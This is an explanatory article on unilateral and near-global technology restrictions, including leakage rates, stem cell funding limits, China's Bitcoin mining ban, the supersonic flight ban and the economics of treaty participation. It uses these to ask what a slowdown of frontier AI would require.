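# Unilateral and near-global technology restrictions: which slowdowns last, and what an AI slowdown would need

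## What does it mean for a technology slowdown to leak or to last?

A technology slowdown is a deliberate attempt to keep a technical activity below the level it would otherwise reach. The activity might be making a chemical, hunting whales with factory ships, enriching uranium, cloning a human embryo, or building the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day (frontier AI). Governments use bans, moratoriums, licences and limits on public funding. A restriction is unilateral when one jurisdiction (a country, or a body such as the European Union that can make and enforce its own rules) acts without matching commitments from others. It is near-global when almost every jurisdiction able to carry out the activity accepts a limit, by treaty or in its own law. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is probably the best-known near-global restriction.

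A restriction can fall short in two ways. Some of the activity may reappear where the rule doesn't apply or continue in secret where it does, which economists call leakage. Or the restriction may reduce activity for a few years and then stop working. Its durability is how long it keeps *worldwide* activity below what it would otherwise have been. A national ban can stay in force for fifty years with perfect compliance at home, but its durability is only two years if foreign producers make up the whole difference in that time.

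### How a restricted activity survives

One route is that people and capital move. A researcher takes a job abroad, or a company builds its next plant across the border. Most of the careful work on this concerns carbon emissions, because many governments have put a price on carbon while their trading partners have not. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies of schemes that cap emissions and let firms trade permits. They found good evidence that such schemes push investment elsewhere, most of all in industries that are easy to move or need little fixed capital. The rule didn't have to be harsh, either. In China's pilot schemes, where permits averaged about $5 per tonne, firms still shifted investment to places the pilots did not cover. (If the same holds for research, which depends on skilled people more than on blast furnaces,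 one would expect it to move readily. That is a guess by analogy.)

The activity can also continue without anyone moving, because rivals elsewhere expand. If a rule raises a firm's costs or forces it to stop, a foreign competitor can sell to its customers instead. Leakage can also happen through prices. If one group of countries burns less oil, oil gets cheaper and everyone else burns more. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives a forestry example in *Land Use, Land-Use Change and Forestry*: less logging in rich countries could tighten the timber supply and cause more deforestation in poorer ones. It also warns that the word "leakage" is misleading because it suggests a dripping pipe, when the flows can be large and predictable.

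Foreign governments may add to this by relaxing their own restrictions. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies why states cooperate, explains why in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). When each additional unit of restraint is worth less than the last, one country's effort reduces what other countries gain from their own, so they do less.

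The remaining route is for work to continue secretly at home. Climate economists have written little about this, and none of the five channels that Chen and colleagues list involves concealment, but it may be the most important route for weapons. A hidden programme can't recruit openly or buy equipment in bulk, so covert work will often be smaller than the open work it replaces. It also makes official figures unreliable, because they count hidden work as work that has stopped.

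### The leakage rate

The standard measure comes from the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), which divides the increase in emissions outside the countries taking action by the reduction inside them. For any technology:

leakage rate = growth elsewhere caused by the restriction ÷ reduction at home caused by the restriction

Suppose a country makes 300 units of a product a year and the rest of the world makes 700. The country passes a law that cuts its output by 100 units. Foreign producers pick up some of its customers and increase their output by 60 units. The leakage rate is 60 ÷ 100, or 60%, and world output falls from 1,000 to 960.

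A ban with 60% leakage still slows the activity it restricts, though people often take the figure to mean that the ban failed. If a country cuts its output by 100 units a year and 60% of the cut leaks abroad, the world makes 40 fewer units each year than it would have. This is a poor deal for the country, which gives up 100 units while everyone shares the benefit of the smaller worldwide cut. In general, the worldwide reduction equals the reduction at home multiplied by one minus the leakage rate. At 100%, the restriction only changes who does the work. Above 100%, it raises the worldwide total, as can happen with pollution when production moves to a dirtier plant. The rate can also be negative, when a restriction spurs a cleaner method that foreigners then adopt and the restricted activity falls abroad as well.

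Covert work also counts as leakage. Suppose an unregistered factory still makes 20 of the 100 units the country claims to have cut. With the 60 made abroad, 80% of the claimed reduction has leaked, and world output has fallen by 20 units.

The leakage rate also changes over time, which affects how long a slowdown lasts. Suppose the rate is 20% in the first year of a ban, when foreign factories are already full, 60% by the fifth, when new ones have opened, and 100% by the tenth. The ban slowed the technology for a bit under ten years, although anyone who measured leakage only in the first year would have judged the ban a success.

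### Why nobody can simply look the rate up

Both halves of the fraction are changes caused by the restriction, and nobody can observe causation directly. Fowlie and Reguant (2018), in *Challenges in the Measurement of Leakage Risk*, define leakage as the foreign increase that the domestic rule *induced*. A later IPCC definition, reprinted in the biodiversity panel IPBES's glossary under *leakage effect*, likewise measures the domestic reduction "relative to a baseline", which is an estimate of what would have happened without the rule.

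The same production figures can imply very different leakage rates, depending on the baseline. In the earlier example, a country cut 100 units while foreign output rose by 60. If foreign output would have risen by 50 anyway, the restriction caused only 10 of the 60, and the leakage rate is 10%. If foreign output would have stayed flat, but collapsing demand at home would have removed 40 of the 100 units without any law, then the restriction removed 60 units and caused 60 to appear abroad, and the leakage rate is 100%.

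Researchers estimate leakage either by running a model of the economy with and without the rule or by looking at what firms did after a real rule took effect. Chen and colleagues could extract a leakage rate from 25 modelling studies, and the rates ranged from about −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Studies of observed data found no statistically significant effect on international trade in goods, though they did find the movement of investment described above. One reason for the gap is that recessions and swings in electricity prices can hide the effect of a permit scheme in real data. Another is that the European scheme gave vulnerable industries generous free permits in the years most of these studies cover, and a rule that barely constrains firms won't cause much leakage. Models also commonly assume that capital doesn't move, which rules out the kind of leakage that shows up most clearly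 in the data.

Leakage also varies widely across countries and sectors, which an average doesn't show. The OECD working paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* estimated leakage rates for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median was about 3% and the average 14%, so a minority of cases leaks heavily while most hardly leak. The high rates were in small open economies and sectors such as basic metals. Another OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, put leakage in cement and steel at around 13% in a self-described back-of-the-envelope calculation.

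None of these percentages should be applied to AI or weapons research. Carbon emissions are measured in tonnes, but research progress has no agreed unit, so the leakage rate for the same law could differ depending on whether it is measured in researchers, money or computing power.

In the modelling studies, the estimated leakage rate is about 4.7 percentage points lower for each additional tenth of global emissions that a scheme covers. Leakage also depends on which countries join. Chen and colleagues cite a model in which leakage through lost competitiveness drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the European Union's effort. A likely reason is that work can leak only to places able to do it, and one large, capable country outside the scheme may take in more of it than many small ones.

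### When the total matters, and when one project is enough

So far we have counted every unit equally, wherever it is made, which is right for some problems. The ozone layer responds to the total quantity of destructive chemicals released, whichever country releases them. A whale population responds, roughly, to the total number of whales killed. In cases like these, 60% leakage leaves 40% of the intended benefit, which may well be worth having.

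For other problems the total is nearly irrelevant. Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorted global public goods by what their supply depends on. (A global public good is something that benefits every country, including those that did nothing to provide it.) AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reprints his scheme, which has five classes:

| Class | Supply depends on | Some of Barrett's examples |
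|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The one best effort | Asteroid defence, knowledge |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all efforts | Ozone protection, slowing climate change |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Nuclear non-proliferation, bans on nuclear testing and on biotechnology research |
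| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time, standards for oil tankers |

Disease eradication is the clearest weakest-link case, because a virus that still circulates in one country has not been eradicated, even if every other country has eliminated it. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods puts defence against a bioterrorist attack in the same class, since a pathogen released in any country threatens all of them.

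Preventing the invention of a dangerous technology follows this pattern too, and the scheme helps explain why. Knowledge is a single-best-effort good, so one successful project anywhere supplies the whole world. American researchers developed the polio vaccines, for example, and every country uses them. That is excellent when everyone wants the invention, but keeping something from being invented requires every capable country to hold back.

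An invented example shows what this means for a 60% leakage rate. Suppose that all ten projects trying to build some new weapon are in one country, and that each has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding in any given year. On average, the first success comes after about a year and a half. The country then bans the work, and six of the ten projects reappear abroad. The average wait rises to a little over two years. The ban has removed 40% of the activity, but it has only delayed the weapon by roughly seven months, without making it any less powerful.

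If the weapon is much harder to build, so that each project has only a one-in-a-hundred chance per year, the same ban with the same leakage stretches the average wait from about ten and a half years to about seventeen. Six extra years could matter a great deal if someone uses them to prepare a defence. So leakage in a weakest-link problem isn't automatically fatal. What it does is turn prevention into delay, and the length of the delay depends on how close the surviving projects are to finishing. (The arithmetic also treats the ten projects as identical and independent. If one of them is far ahead and happens to be among the six that survive, the ban may buy nothing. If moving abroad costs every team its equipment and half its staff, it buys more.)

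Barrett classes non-proliferation and bans on biotechnology research as mutual restraint rather than as weakest-link goods, where one country's failure is enough to defeat the whole effort. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good. Once every other country had got rid of the disease, the last one had a very strong reason to eliminate it too, because it could then stop vaccinating. With a weapon, the incentive may well run the other way, because the last country to hold it has an advantage over all the others. A ban on a dangerous invention can therefore be as easy for one country to defeat as a weakest-link good, while the temptation to defect grows as others comply.

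The scheme assumes that the outcome is good for everyone, which limits its use for technology bans in particular. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly, reviewing the book, accepted most of it but objected when Barrett extended the framework to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. Anomaly (2009) argued that the framework is attractive because it deals with outcomes that everybody can recognise as beneficial whatever their morals, but that many people have no opinion on such bans or might come to want the treatments. If he is right, a country that stays out of a cloning ban may simply disagree with it, rather than be free-riding (benefiting from other states' restraint without restraining itself).

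Frontier AI does not fit into one class, because people fear different things from it. Harms that grow with the amount of use would behave like emissions, so a leaky national restriction would still reduce them. A system capable of catastrophe would behave like the new weapon, because its effects could spread beyond the place where it was built. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, prefers international agreements to domestic rules in large part because no jurisdiction can contain the harms within its borders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), drawn up by an international group of scientists, describes AI as "a technology that does not respect borders".

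Ozone loss crosses borders, as AI harms do, yet a 60% leakage rate is tolerable there. The weakest-link reading of AI therefore also requires that a single system could do damage on a world scale, and people who doubt this have good reason to worry less about leakage. AI Impacts divides the problem differently. It treats the temptation to seize the benefits of a superhuman AI for one country as a matter of mutual restraint, and the technical work of making such a system safe as a single best effort, which one country could carry out for everyone, at least if no race were pushing it to hurry.

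## What happened when one country restricted a technology alone?

Few unilateral restrictions leave a record of where the work went. Restrictions on stem cell research do, because scientific papers list their authors' addresses. Restrictions on Bitcoin mining leave a partial record, because anyone can see the whole network's computing power, though not where the machines are.

### American limits on stem cell money

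Human embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Biologists hoped the cells would lead to new therapies, while opponents objected that extracting them destroys the embryo. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced a compromise. Federal money could fund research on cell lines (colonies that renew themselves in the laboratory) that already existed, but not the creation of new lines or research on them. President Obama reversed the policy in March 2009.

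Bush's policy was much milder than a ban. Companies, charities and state governments could spend what they liked. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) point out in *Growing Stem Cells* that the policy brought the first federal funding for research on these cells. But scientists had expected more, because the Clinton administration had invited grant proposals the year before. Mouse cells had also contaminated most of the eligible lines, leaving them nearly useless for therapy. And a laboratory that used federal money for old lines and private money for new ones had to keep the two kinds of work physically separate.

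To estimate what American scientists would have done without the policy, Furman and colleagues used RNA interference, a way of switching off individual genes, as a comparison. The policy didn't affect this field, which American researchers had also pioneered in 1998 and which biologists found about equally exciting. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, and counted the papers that cited them each year until 2007, separating those with an American corresponding address from the rest.

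They then made a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose foreign citations double in both fields and American citations to RNA interference papers also double, but American citations to the stem cell papers rise only from 100 to 120. Based on RNA interference, the comparison field, we would expect 200, so the American shortfall is 40%.

American output was about 35 to 40% below the expected level over the whole period, and most of the shortfall came early. The gap was about 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By the last year it was too small to distinguish from zero.

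The shortfall also began before the policy could have had much effect. It was already 51% in 2001, although Bush only announced the policy in August and projects in this field take six months to a year to be published. The new administration had put pending grant proposals on hold, and for months nobody knew what it would allow. Furman and colleagues accept that this uncertainty, rather than the policy itself, may have discouraged some of the work, which would explain part of the shortfall.

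Scientists with funding and foreign collaborators recovered first. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities had nearly caught up by the end of the period, but those at other institutions had not. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign co-authors dipped in 2001 and then showed no further effect, while papers by purely American teams fell the most.

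Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, studied the same policy and found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They searched a large database for every paper on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, rather than following citations, and found 1,847. They compared each country's share of these papers with its share of papers in two other fields, RNA interference again and stem cell research that uses adult or animal cells. They also sorted countries into 34 with flexible rules and 10 with constraining ones, such as Germany, Italy and Japan. A paper by authors from several countries counted for each of them.

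| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cell research | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

*Shares of papers from 1999 to 2010 (from 1998 for RNA interference), from Vakili and colleagues.*

America's share of the restricted field was as high as its share of the unrestricted fields, so the restriction is not visible in these numbers.

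These findings conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues pooled the whole decade. Scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years after the 1998 discovery, about 2% of the total, so a slump in 2002 hardly affects the pooled result. Their yearly counts do show an early American lag. Furman and colleagues' data ended in 2007, just as the gap closed. American scientists probably lost about three years of momentum while the field was still small and then caught up, so the effect appears large in the first years but absent over the whole decade.

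The studies also differ in their comparison fields. Vakili and colleagues used other stem cell research as one of theirs. Furman and colleagues rejected it as their main one because laboratories could easily switch between human embryonic cells and mouse or adult cells, so the policy probably affected that research too. This can't explain the whole difference in results, since the American share also matches in RNA interference, which both teams used. Counting joint papers in full for every country also matters. Nearly 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors, so some of the 34% is work that Americans co-authored while the restricted part was done in Israel or Britain.

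Furman and colleagues' figure may overstate the American loss, because it compares Americans with foreigners, and the policy may have changed what the foreigners did. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people in the field said that American reluctance had given their countries an opening. If foreign laboratories worked harder because of the American policy, the gap includes extra foreign work as well as lost American work.

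Both teams found that the policy had some effect. Vakili and colleagues cite Moon and Cho (2014), who found that Americans fell behind by about 6%, relative to their performance in the field overall, in deriving new cell lines, which federal money could no longer support. Derivation made up less than a tenth of the papers, and it was where Americans worked most with foreigners. Within the United States, the work became concentrated in states that funded it. State governments provided $250 million in 2007 alone, and California produced 30% of American papers. Vakili and colleagues give these funds a good deal of credit for the recovery, but Furman and colleagues date the rebound from 2004 and the first state research grants from December 2005. This timing suggests that private money and foreign partners better explain the early recovery, and that state money helped later.

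Countries whose laws constrained research on human embryonic stem cells wrote 11% of the papers on those cells, compared with 28% of other stem cell papers. Germany, Japan and France each had about half the share expected from their other stem cell work, and Italy had about a quarter. Scientists who face criminal penalties have to move, change subject or find a partner abroad, whereas those who can't get a federal grant can look for a donor. The classification is a bit rough, since Furman and colleagues list Japan among the more permissive countries, but the pattern holds without Japan. The remaining countries wrote 7% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells and 19% of the others.

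The table can't prove that work moved from constrained countries to flexible ones, because shares always add up to 100%. Suppose constrained countries publish 28 of 100 papers. If they drop to 11 and other countries pick up the other 17, the constrained share falls to 11% and leakage is complete. If they drop to 9 and other countries publish no more than before, the total falls to 81 and the constrained share is also 11%, with no leakage. The interviews and foreign co-authorships suggest that some work did move, and firms that want to edit human embryos are now trying to move theirs, but how much the world's research slowed remains unknown.

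### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs without a central bank. Computers around the world, called miners, compete to add the next batch of transactions to its shared ledger. They do this by making guesses, and the winner receives new coins. The network's computing power, or hashrate, is the number of guesses it makes per second, counted in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses).

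Bitcoin mining moves abroad very easily when one country bans it. A coin mined in Kazakhstan is worth the same as one mined in China, and the machines are small enough to ship. Many Chinese miners were already used to moving them, because each year they took their equipment from Xinjiang, where they used coal power, to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season. The network also makes its mining puzzle easier when miners drop out, so a ban in one country raises the earnings of machines everywhere else.

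In June 2021 the Chinese government banned Bitcoin mining. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the network's computing power fell to a low of 57 exahashes per second on 27 June. By 21 December it had recovered to 194, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248. The ban reduced total worldwide mining for about six months.

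The network's return to its old level by December slightly understates the ban's effect, because it had been growing and would presumably have kept growing without the ban. Some slowdown probably lasted beyond the six months, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

Much of the mining moved to the United States, whose share of the network rose from about 17% in April 2021 to 35% in August (Rauchs, 2021, *Geographic shift*). Kazakhstan's share rose from 8% to 18% over the same months. Kazakhstan then ran short of electricity, raised taxes on miners and cracked down on unregistered ones, and by mid-2026 it had dropped out of the ten largest mining countries. By the time Kazakhstan became less welcoming, miners had other countries to move to.

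It is harder to say how much mining left China. The Cambridge researchers estimate miners' locations from the internet addresses of those who belong to a few cooperating pools, which are groups that combine their computing power and split the coins. Those pools covered about 37% of the network in the data behind *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). A miner in China who connects through a foreign proxy server shows up as foreign. China's measured share was 46% in April 2021, zero in July and August, and 22% in September.

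Thirty exahashes of hidden mining is too much to build in a month. The Cambridge researchers think it more likely that many Chinese miners kept working during the summer behind foreign proxies, then switched to local ones as they grew more confident that the authorities wouldn't find them. They had a reason to switch, because the slower connection through a foreign proxy costs a miner money. Foreign proxies would also explain why Ireland and Germany together appeared to host about 9% of the world's mining in August 2021, despite little or no sign of real mining in either country.

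Hidden locations can't explain everything, however, because a proxy hides where a machine is but doesn't change total computing power worldwide. That total fell by 38% in June, which Rauchs says was roughly China's share at the time, so most Chinese machines did shut down for a while. The zeros recorded for July and August probably hid a minority of operators who had never stopped and a growing number who had started again.

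The baseline matters here too. China's share had been sliding for well over a year before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, or about one and a half points a month. If that slide had simply continued, China would have had about 32% of the network in January 2022. The Cambridge estimate for that month is 21%. On this crude reckoning the ban accounts for about 11 points of the 25-point fall, and the rest was already on its way. (A straight line is a poor forecast, and concealment makes the 21% itself doubtful. The point is that comparing April with January credits the ban with too much.)

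Bitcoin mining continues in China. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) ranked China third in the world in October 2025, with 14.1% of the network, or about 145 exahashes per second. Hashrate Index belongs to Luxor, a company that runs a mining pool and trades mining machines, and it makes its own estimates, so its figures are not a direct continuation of the Cambridge series. Still, 145 exahashes per second is about two and a half times the whole world's hashrate on its lowest day in June 2021. Better machines explain much of that growth, but mining was illegal in China throughout. According to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025), most of the industry already accepted that mining had never entirely left the country.

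Enforcement reduces mining when it happens, though the authorities were still searching for machines five years after the ban. ForkLog reports that analysts linked a drop in Chinese computing power in early 2026 to raids in Xinjiang the previous December. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts China's share of global hashrate at 12.2% in the third quarter, with 8% less computing power than a year earlier.

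Whether the ban worked depends on its goal. If China wanted to remove an energy-intensive and financially risky business from its own territory, it achieved much of that. But the ban had little effect on Bitcoin mining worldwide after the first six months. It may also have harmed the climate, since the Cambridge researchers cite work by de Vries and colleagues suggesting that it increased Bitcoin's environmental footprint. That would mean leakage above 100%, at least when measured by emissions rather than by the number of guesses miners' computers make.

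For comparison, the price of bitcoin fell by about half between October 2025 and mid-2026, and Philpot reports that bitcoin's worldwide computing power dropped roughly 12% from its December peak as older machines became unprofitable. This drop was smaller than the one in June 2021, but miners can't avoid a low price by moving their machines to another country.

### When one country's rule binds others

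European resistance to genetically modified crops pushed research out of Europe in a similar way. The European Union approved no new modified crops for several years around the turn of the century, and many of its members have kept them out of their fields since. In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move its plant biotechnology headquarters from Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina, and stop developing crops meant only for the European market. It blamed a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians. Farmers in North and South America went on planting modified crops, and Europe went on importing modified soya to feed its animals. But Europe had some influence on foreign producers as a buyer. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a modified wheat after North American growers worried that buyers in Europe and Japan would reject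 their harvest.

An industry that needs a country's market can't escape the country's rules by moving. Supersonic flight is the clearest example. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. Military test flights over American cities had brought thousands of complaints about noise and damage, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The ban was meant to protect the public from sonic booms, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026).

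No supersonic airliner has carried passengers between New York and Los Angeles at full speed. The British-French Concorde, the only one that stayed in service for long, flew its supersonic routes mainly over the Atlantic, and only two airlines operated it regularly. A company could have built a supersonic airliner in any country, but the airlines that bought it couldn't have flown it at full speed on some of the richest long-distance routes in the world.

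The ban was only one of several obstacles to supersonic airliners. Congress had cut off money for the American one in 1971, two years before the ban. Pan Am and TWA, the American airlines most likely to buy Concorde, gave up their options on it in January 1973, before the rule took effect. The oil price shock that autumn then made an aircraft that burned so much fuel per passenger much more expensive to run. Several European countries also forbade sonic booms over their land, so the American rule wasn't entirely unilateral. The Soviet Union did fly a supersonic airliner over land, between Moscow and Alma-Ata, but withdrew it from passenger service in 1978 after less than a year, which suggests that supersonic travel was a poor business even where it was legal. The ban probably did more to discourage a second generation of aircraft than to end the first.

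Even so, the supersonic case differs greatly from stem cells and Bitcoin because the rules applied to different things. The supersonic rule applied where people would use the product, no matter who made it or where. The Chinese ban applied to miners in China, so a miner abroad could still sell coins to anyone. Bush's policy applied to American grants, and American scientists could read a result from Singapore the day it appeared. If the United States had instead refused to approve any therapy based on new cell lines, foreign companies would have had to consider whether sales in the rest of the world justified the investment.

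The market also has to be so large that producers can't rely on other markets instead. When Europe kept genetically modified crops out of its fields, seed companies could still sell in the Americas, so Europe lost the research while other countries kept growing the crops. A small country that banned supersonic flight would only have lengthened a few journeys. Violations also have to be hard to hide. People for miles around can hear a sonic boom, but a shed of cryptocurrency mining machines in Xinjiang looks much like any other shed.

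A rule of this kind doesn't need foreign governments to agree. When one country gives up a technology, others sometimes choose to do the same, but the American rule applied to Concorde's makers whether or not the British and French governments liked it. Because such a rule works on people who want customers, it would have little effect on a government that wanted a technology for its own use, or on a project that could pay for itself without selling anything in the restricting country.

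A unilateral restriction also lasts only as long as the country wants it to. In June 2025 President Trump signed *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, an order that gave the FAA 180 days to repeal the US ban on civil supersonic flight over land. The stated reasons were better technology and American leadership in fast aircraft. The deadline, 3 December, passed without a repeal. On 30 June 2026 the FAA announced a proposal instead, and published it two days later.

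The proposal would replace the speed limit with a noise limit. An aircraft could fly faster than sound over land if the pressure of its boom at the ground stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, a small fraction of what Concorde produced. Pilots can meet this limit with a technique called Mach cutoff, choosing a speed and altitude at which the atmosphere bends the boom back upwards before it reaches the ground. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that the American company Boom Supersonic flew its XB-1 test aircraft this way in February 2025. The company needed a special authorization for its test programme, but the 1973 rules had always allowed these, so the ban held back commercial service without stopping the research that may now lead to its repeal.

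The ban was still in force when the FAA made its proposal. The agency took comments until 17 August 2026, and environmental groups and noise campaigners were preparing to object. It also planned to propose a separate rule on take-off and landing noise, and no manufacturer can certify a new supersonic airliner without that rule. It aims to finish both rules by mid-2027. In March 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would make the FAA allow flights whose booms don't reach the ground. The bill was awaiting action in the Senate in July, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026).

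If the rule goes through, the United States will have imposed the restriction and lifted it more than fifty years later, acting alone both times. Foreign manufacturers will again be free to build for the American market, but their aircraft will still have to slow down over any other country that keeps its ban.

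## Why do countries stay out of treaties, and what makes them join?

When one country restricts a technology alone, it bears the whole burden while every country shares the benefit. A treaty can spread that burden, because each signatory gives something up in return for the others doing the same. But there is no world government to make a state sign, and a state that stays out still benefits from what the signatories achieve. This free-riding can leave a problem unsolved even when every government wants it solved.

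*Climate Clubs*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2015), roughly estimates how much free-riding weakens climate policy. The efficient carbon price equals the worldwide harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. A country that considers only its own interest sets a price equal to that harm multiplied by its share of the world economy, so a country with a tenth of the world's output charges a tenth of the efficient price. Averaged across actual countries, the price comes to about 12% of the efficient one. This estimate rests on the simplifying assumption that harm is proportional to output. Large countries free-ride less than small ones because they receive more of the benefit of their own restraint.

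### Which treaties can hold without a policeman

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which treaties could survive with no third party to enforce them. In a self-enforcing agreement, no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists took these conditions from the study of cartels, where each firm is tempted to leave and undercut the rest.

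An invented example shows how demanding they are. Ten equal states can each restrain some activity or carry on with it. Restraint costs a state 3.5 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. If s states restrain:

member's payoff = s − 3.5

outsider's payoff = s

No state restrains alone, since it would lose 3.5 and gain 1. If all ten restrain, each has a net gain of 6.5. But a group acting in its members' common interest will restrain only if it has at least four members. With four members, each has a net gain of 0.5, while the six outsiders gain 4 each without restraining.

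This group of four is stable. If a member leaves, the remaining three would lose by continuing, so they stop, and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. If an outsider joins, its payoff falls from 4 to 1.5. A group of five is not stable, because the other four would continue if a member left, and the leaver's payoff would rise from 1.5 to 4. A state stays in only if the treaty would collapse without it, so every larger group is unstable too. In the group of all ten, a member that leaves raises its payoff from 6.5 to 9.

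In this kind of model, the size of the stable group is the cost of restraint divided by the benefit it gives each state, rounded up to a whole number (McEvoy and Stranlund 2006, *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*). That size doesn't depend on how many states there are in the world, so with 200 states instead of ten the stable group would still be four.

Changing the cost of restraint in the example gives an odd result:

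| Cost of restraint | Size of stable group | Total gain with that group | Total gain if all ten restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

In an example with ten states, all ten join a treaty only when restraint costs almost as much as it is worth, so the treaty achieves very little. When restraint costs little and a full treaty would be worth a great deal, two states benefit from restraint even if no one else joins, so the other eight stay out. Barrett (1998) proved a version of this in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, showing that around 200 countries can sustain full cooperation, but only if the total gains from it are small.

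### Why the models say three and the world says 190

In the ten-state example, a state either restrains or doesn't. Most economic models let it choose how much to restrain, and each further step costs more than the last. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a survey of the theory, works through the usual version, in which restraint of x units costs a state x²/2 and benefits every other state by x. Treaty members choose the amount that is best for them jointly, so each restrains by one unit for each fellow member.

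In a group of three, each state therefore restrains by 2 units, loses 2 by doing so, and gains 2 from each partner's restraint, for a net gain of 2. If one leaves, the other two reduce their restraint to 1 unit each. The leaver then gains 2 without restraining, the same as if it had stayed. In a group of four, each state restrains by 3 units, loses 4.5 and gains 9, for a net gain of 4.5. A leaver would gain 2 from each of the remaining three, or 6, so it would do better by leaving. The largest stable group is therefore three. More severe harm doesn't make larger groups stable, because the payoffs from joining and from staying out rise in the same proportion.

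Nordhaus gets nearly the same answer for climate policy. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would reach a fifth of the efficient level, compared with a tenth without cooperation.

Real treaties are often much larger than this, which economists call a paradox. It is less puzzling if large treaties require little of their members. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply so well with their treaties because they avoid signing ones that would require much of them. Harstad's comparison of the two main climate treaties fits this argument. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 bound only 37 countries to cut emissions, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it found its target costly. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has 195 signatories, but each chooses its own pledge, which is not legally binding.

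Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, offer another explanation: governments join treaties to bind their successors. A government may want its successors to protect a wetland but prefer not to spend the money itself this year. A treaty that binds them benefits the government whatever other countries do. By their formula, a treaty could have up to eight members if pollution does a tenth as much harm in each other country as at home, and if governments discount everything in the future by a fifth on top of ordinary discounting. If the pollution does as much harm abroad as at home, as carbon dioxide does, the limit drops back to three. The explanation therefore fits conservation treaties well but fits truly global problems rather poorly.

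### Thresholds and the threat to walk away

Many treaties contain a minimum participation threshold, a clause under which the treaty takes effect only once a stated number or share of states has ratified it. Suppose the ten states set a threshold of ten, so that one refusal would stop the treaty and deny the refuser the 6.5 it would gain by joining. If one state refuses anyway, the other nine would each still gain 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 by restraining without it, so they would do better to rewrite the clause and go ahead. The refuser then gains 9 without restraining. The threat to abandon the treaty is weak because carrying it out would mean nine states giving up 5.5 each to punish one.

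The threat is fully credible only with a threshold of four, because three states would lose by going ahead. But the stable group has four members even without a threshold.

A weak threat may still be enough, though. Refusing is worth 9 if the others go ahead and nothing if they give up, while ratifying is worth 6.5. A state should therefore ratify if it thinks the talks have more than about a 28% chance of collapsing without it. Negotiations collapse for many reasons, including domestic politics, so a government might reasonably put the chance that high.

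Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why states that know they will be tempted to free-ride would bind themselves with a minimum participation clause. In their model, the states choose the threshold themselves, and the clause holds together a treaty that some states join and others don't. An earlier working paper, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), used the same model to explain why countries often all agree on a threshold when some of them don't intend to sign. In the ten-state example, a state that expects to stay outside gets 4 when four states restrain, but 9 if the nine others sign a treaty with a threshold of nine and the clause holds. It should therefore vote for the clause.

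A high threshold for entry into force also carries a risk, because it can let the least willing state block the treaty. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only once rich countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the treaty couldn't reach this level without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, some months after the European Union agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states. Several of them, including the United States, China and India, still haven't ratified it, so it has never entered into force.

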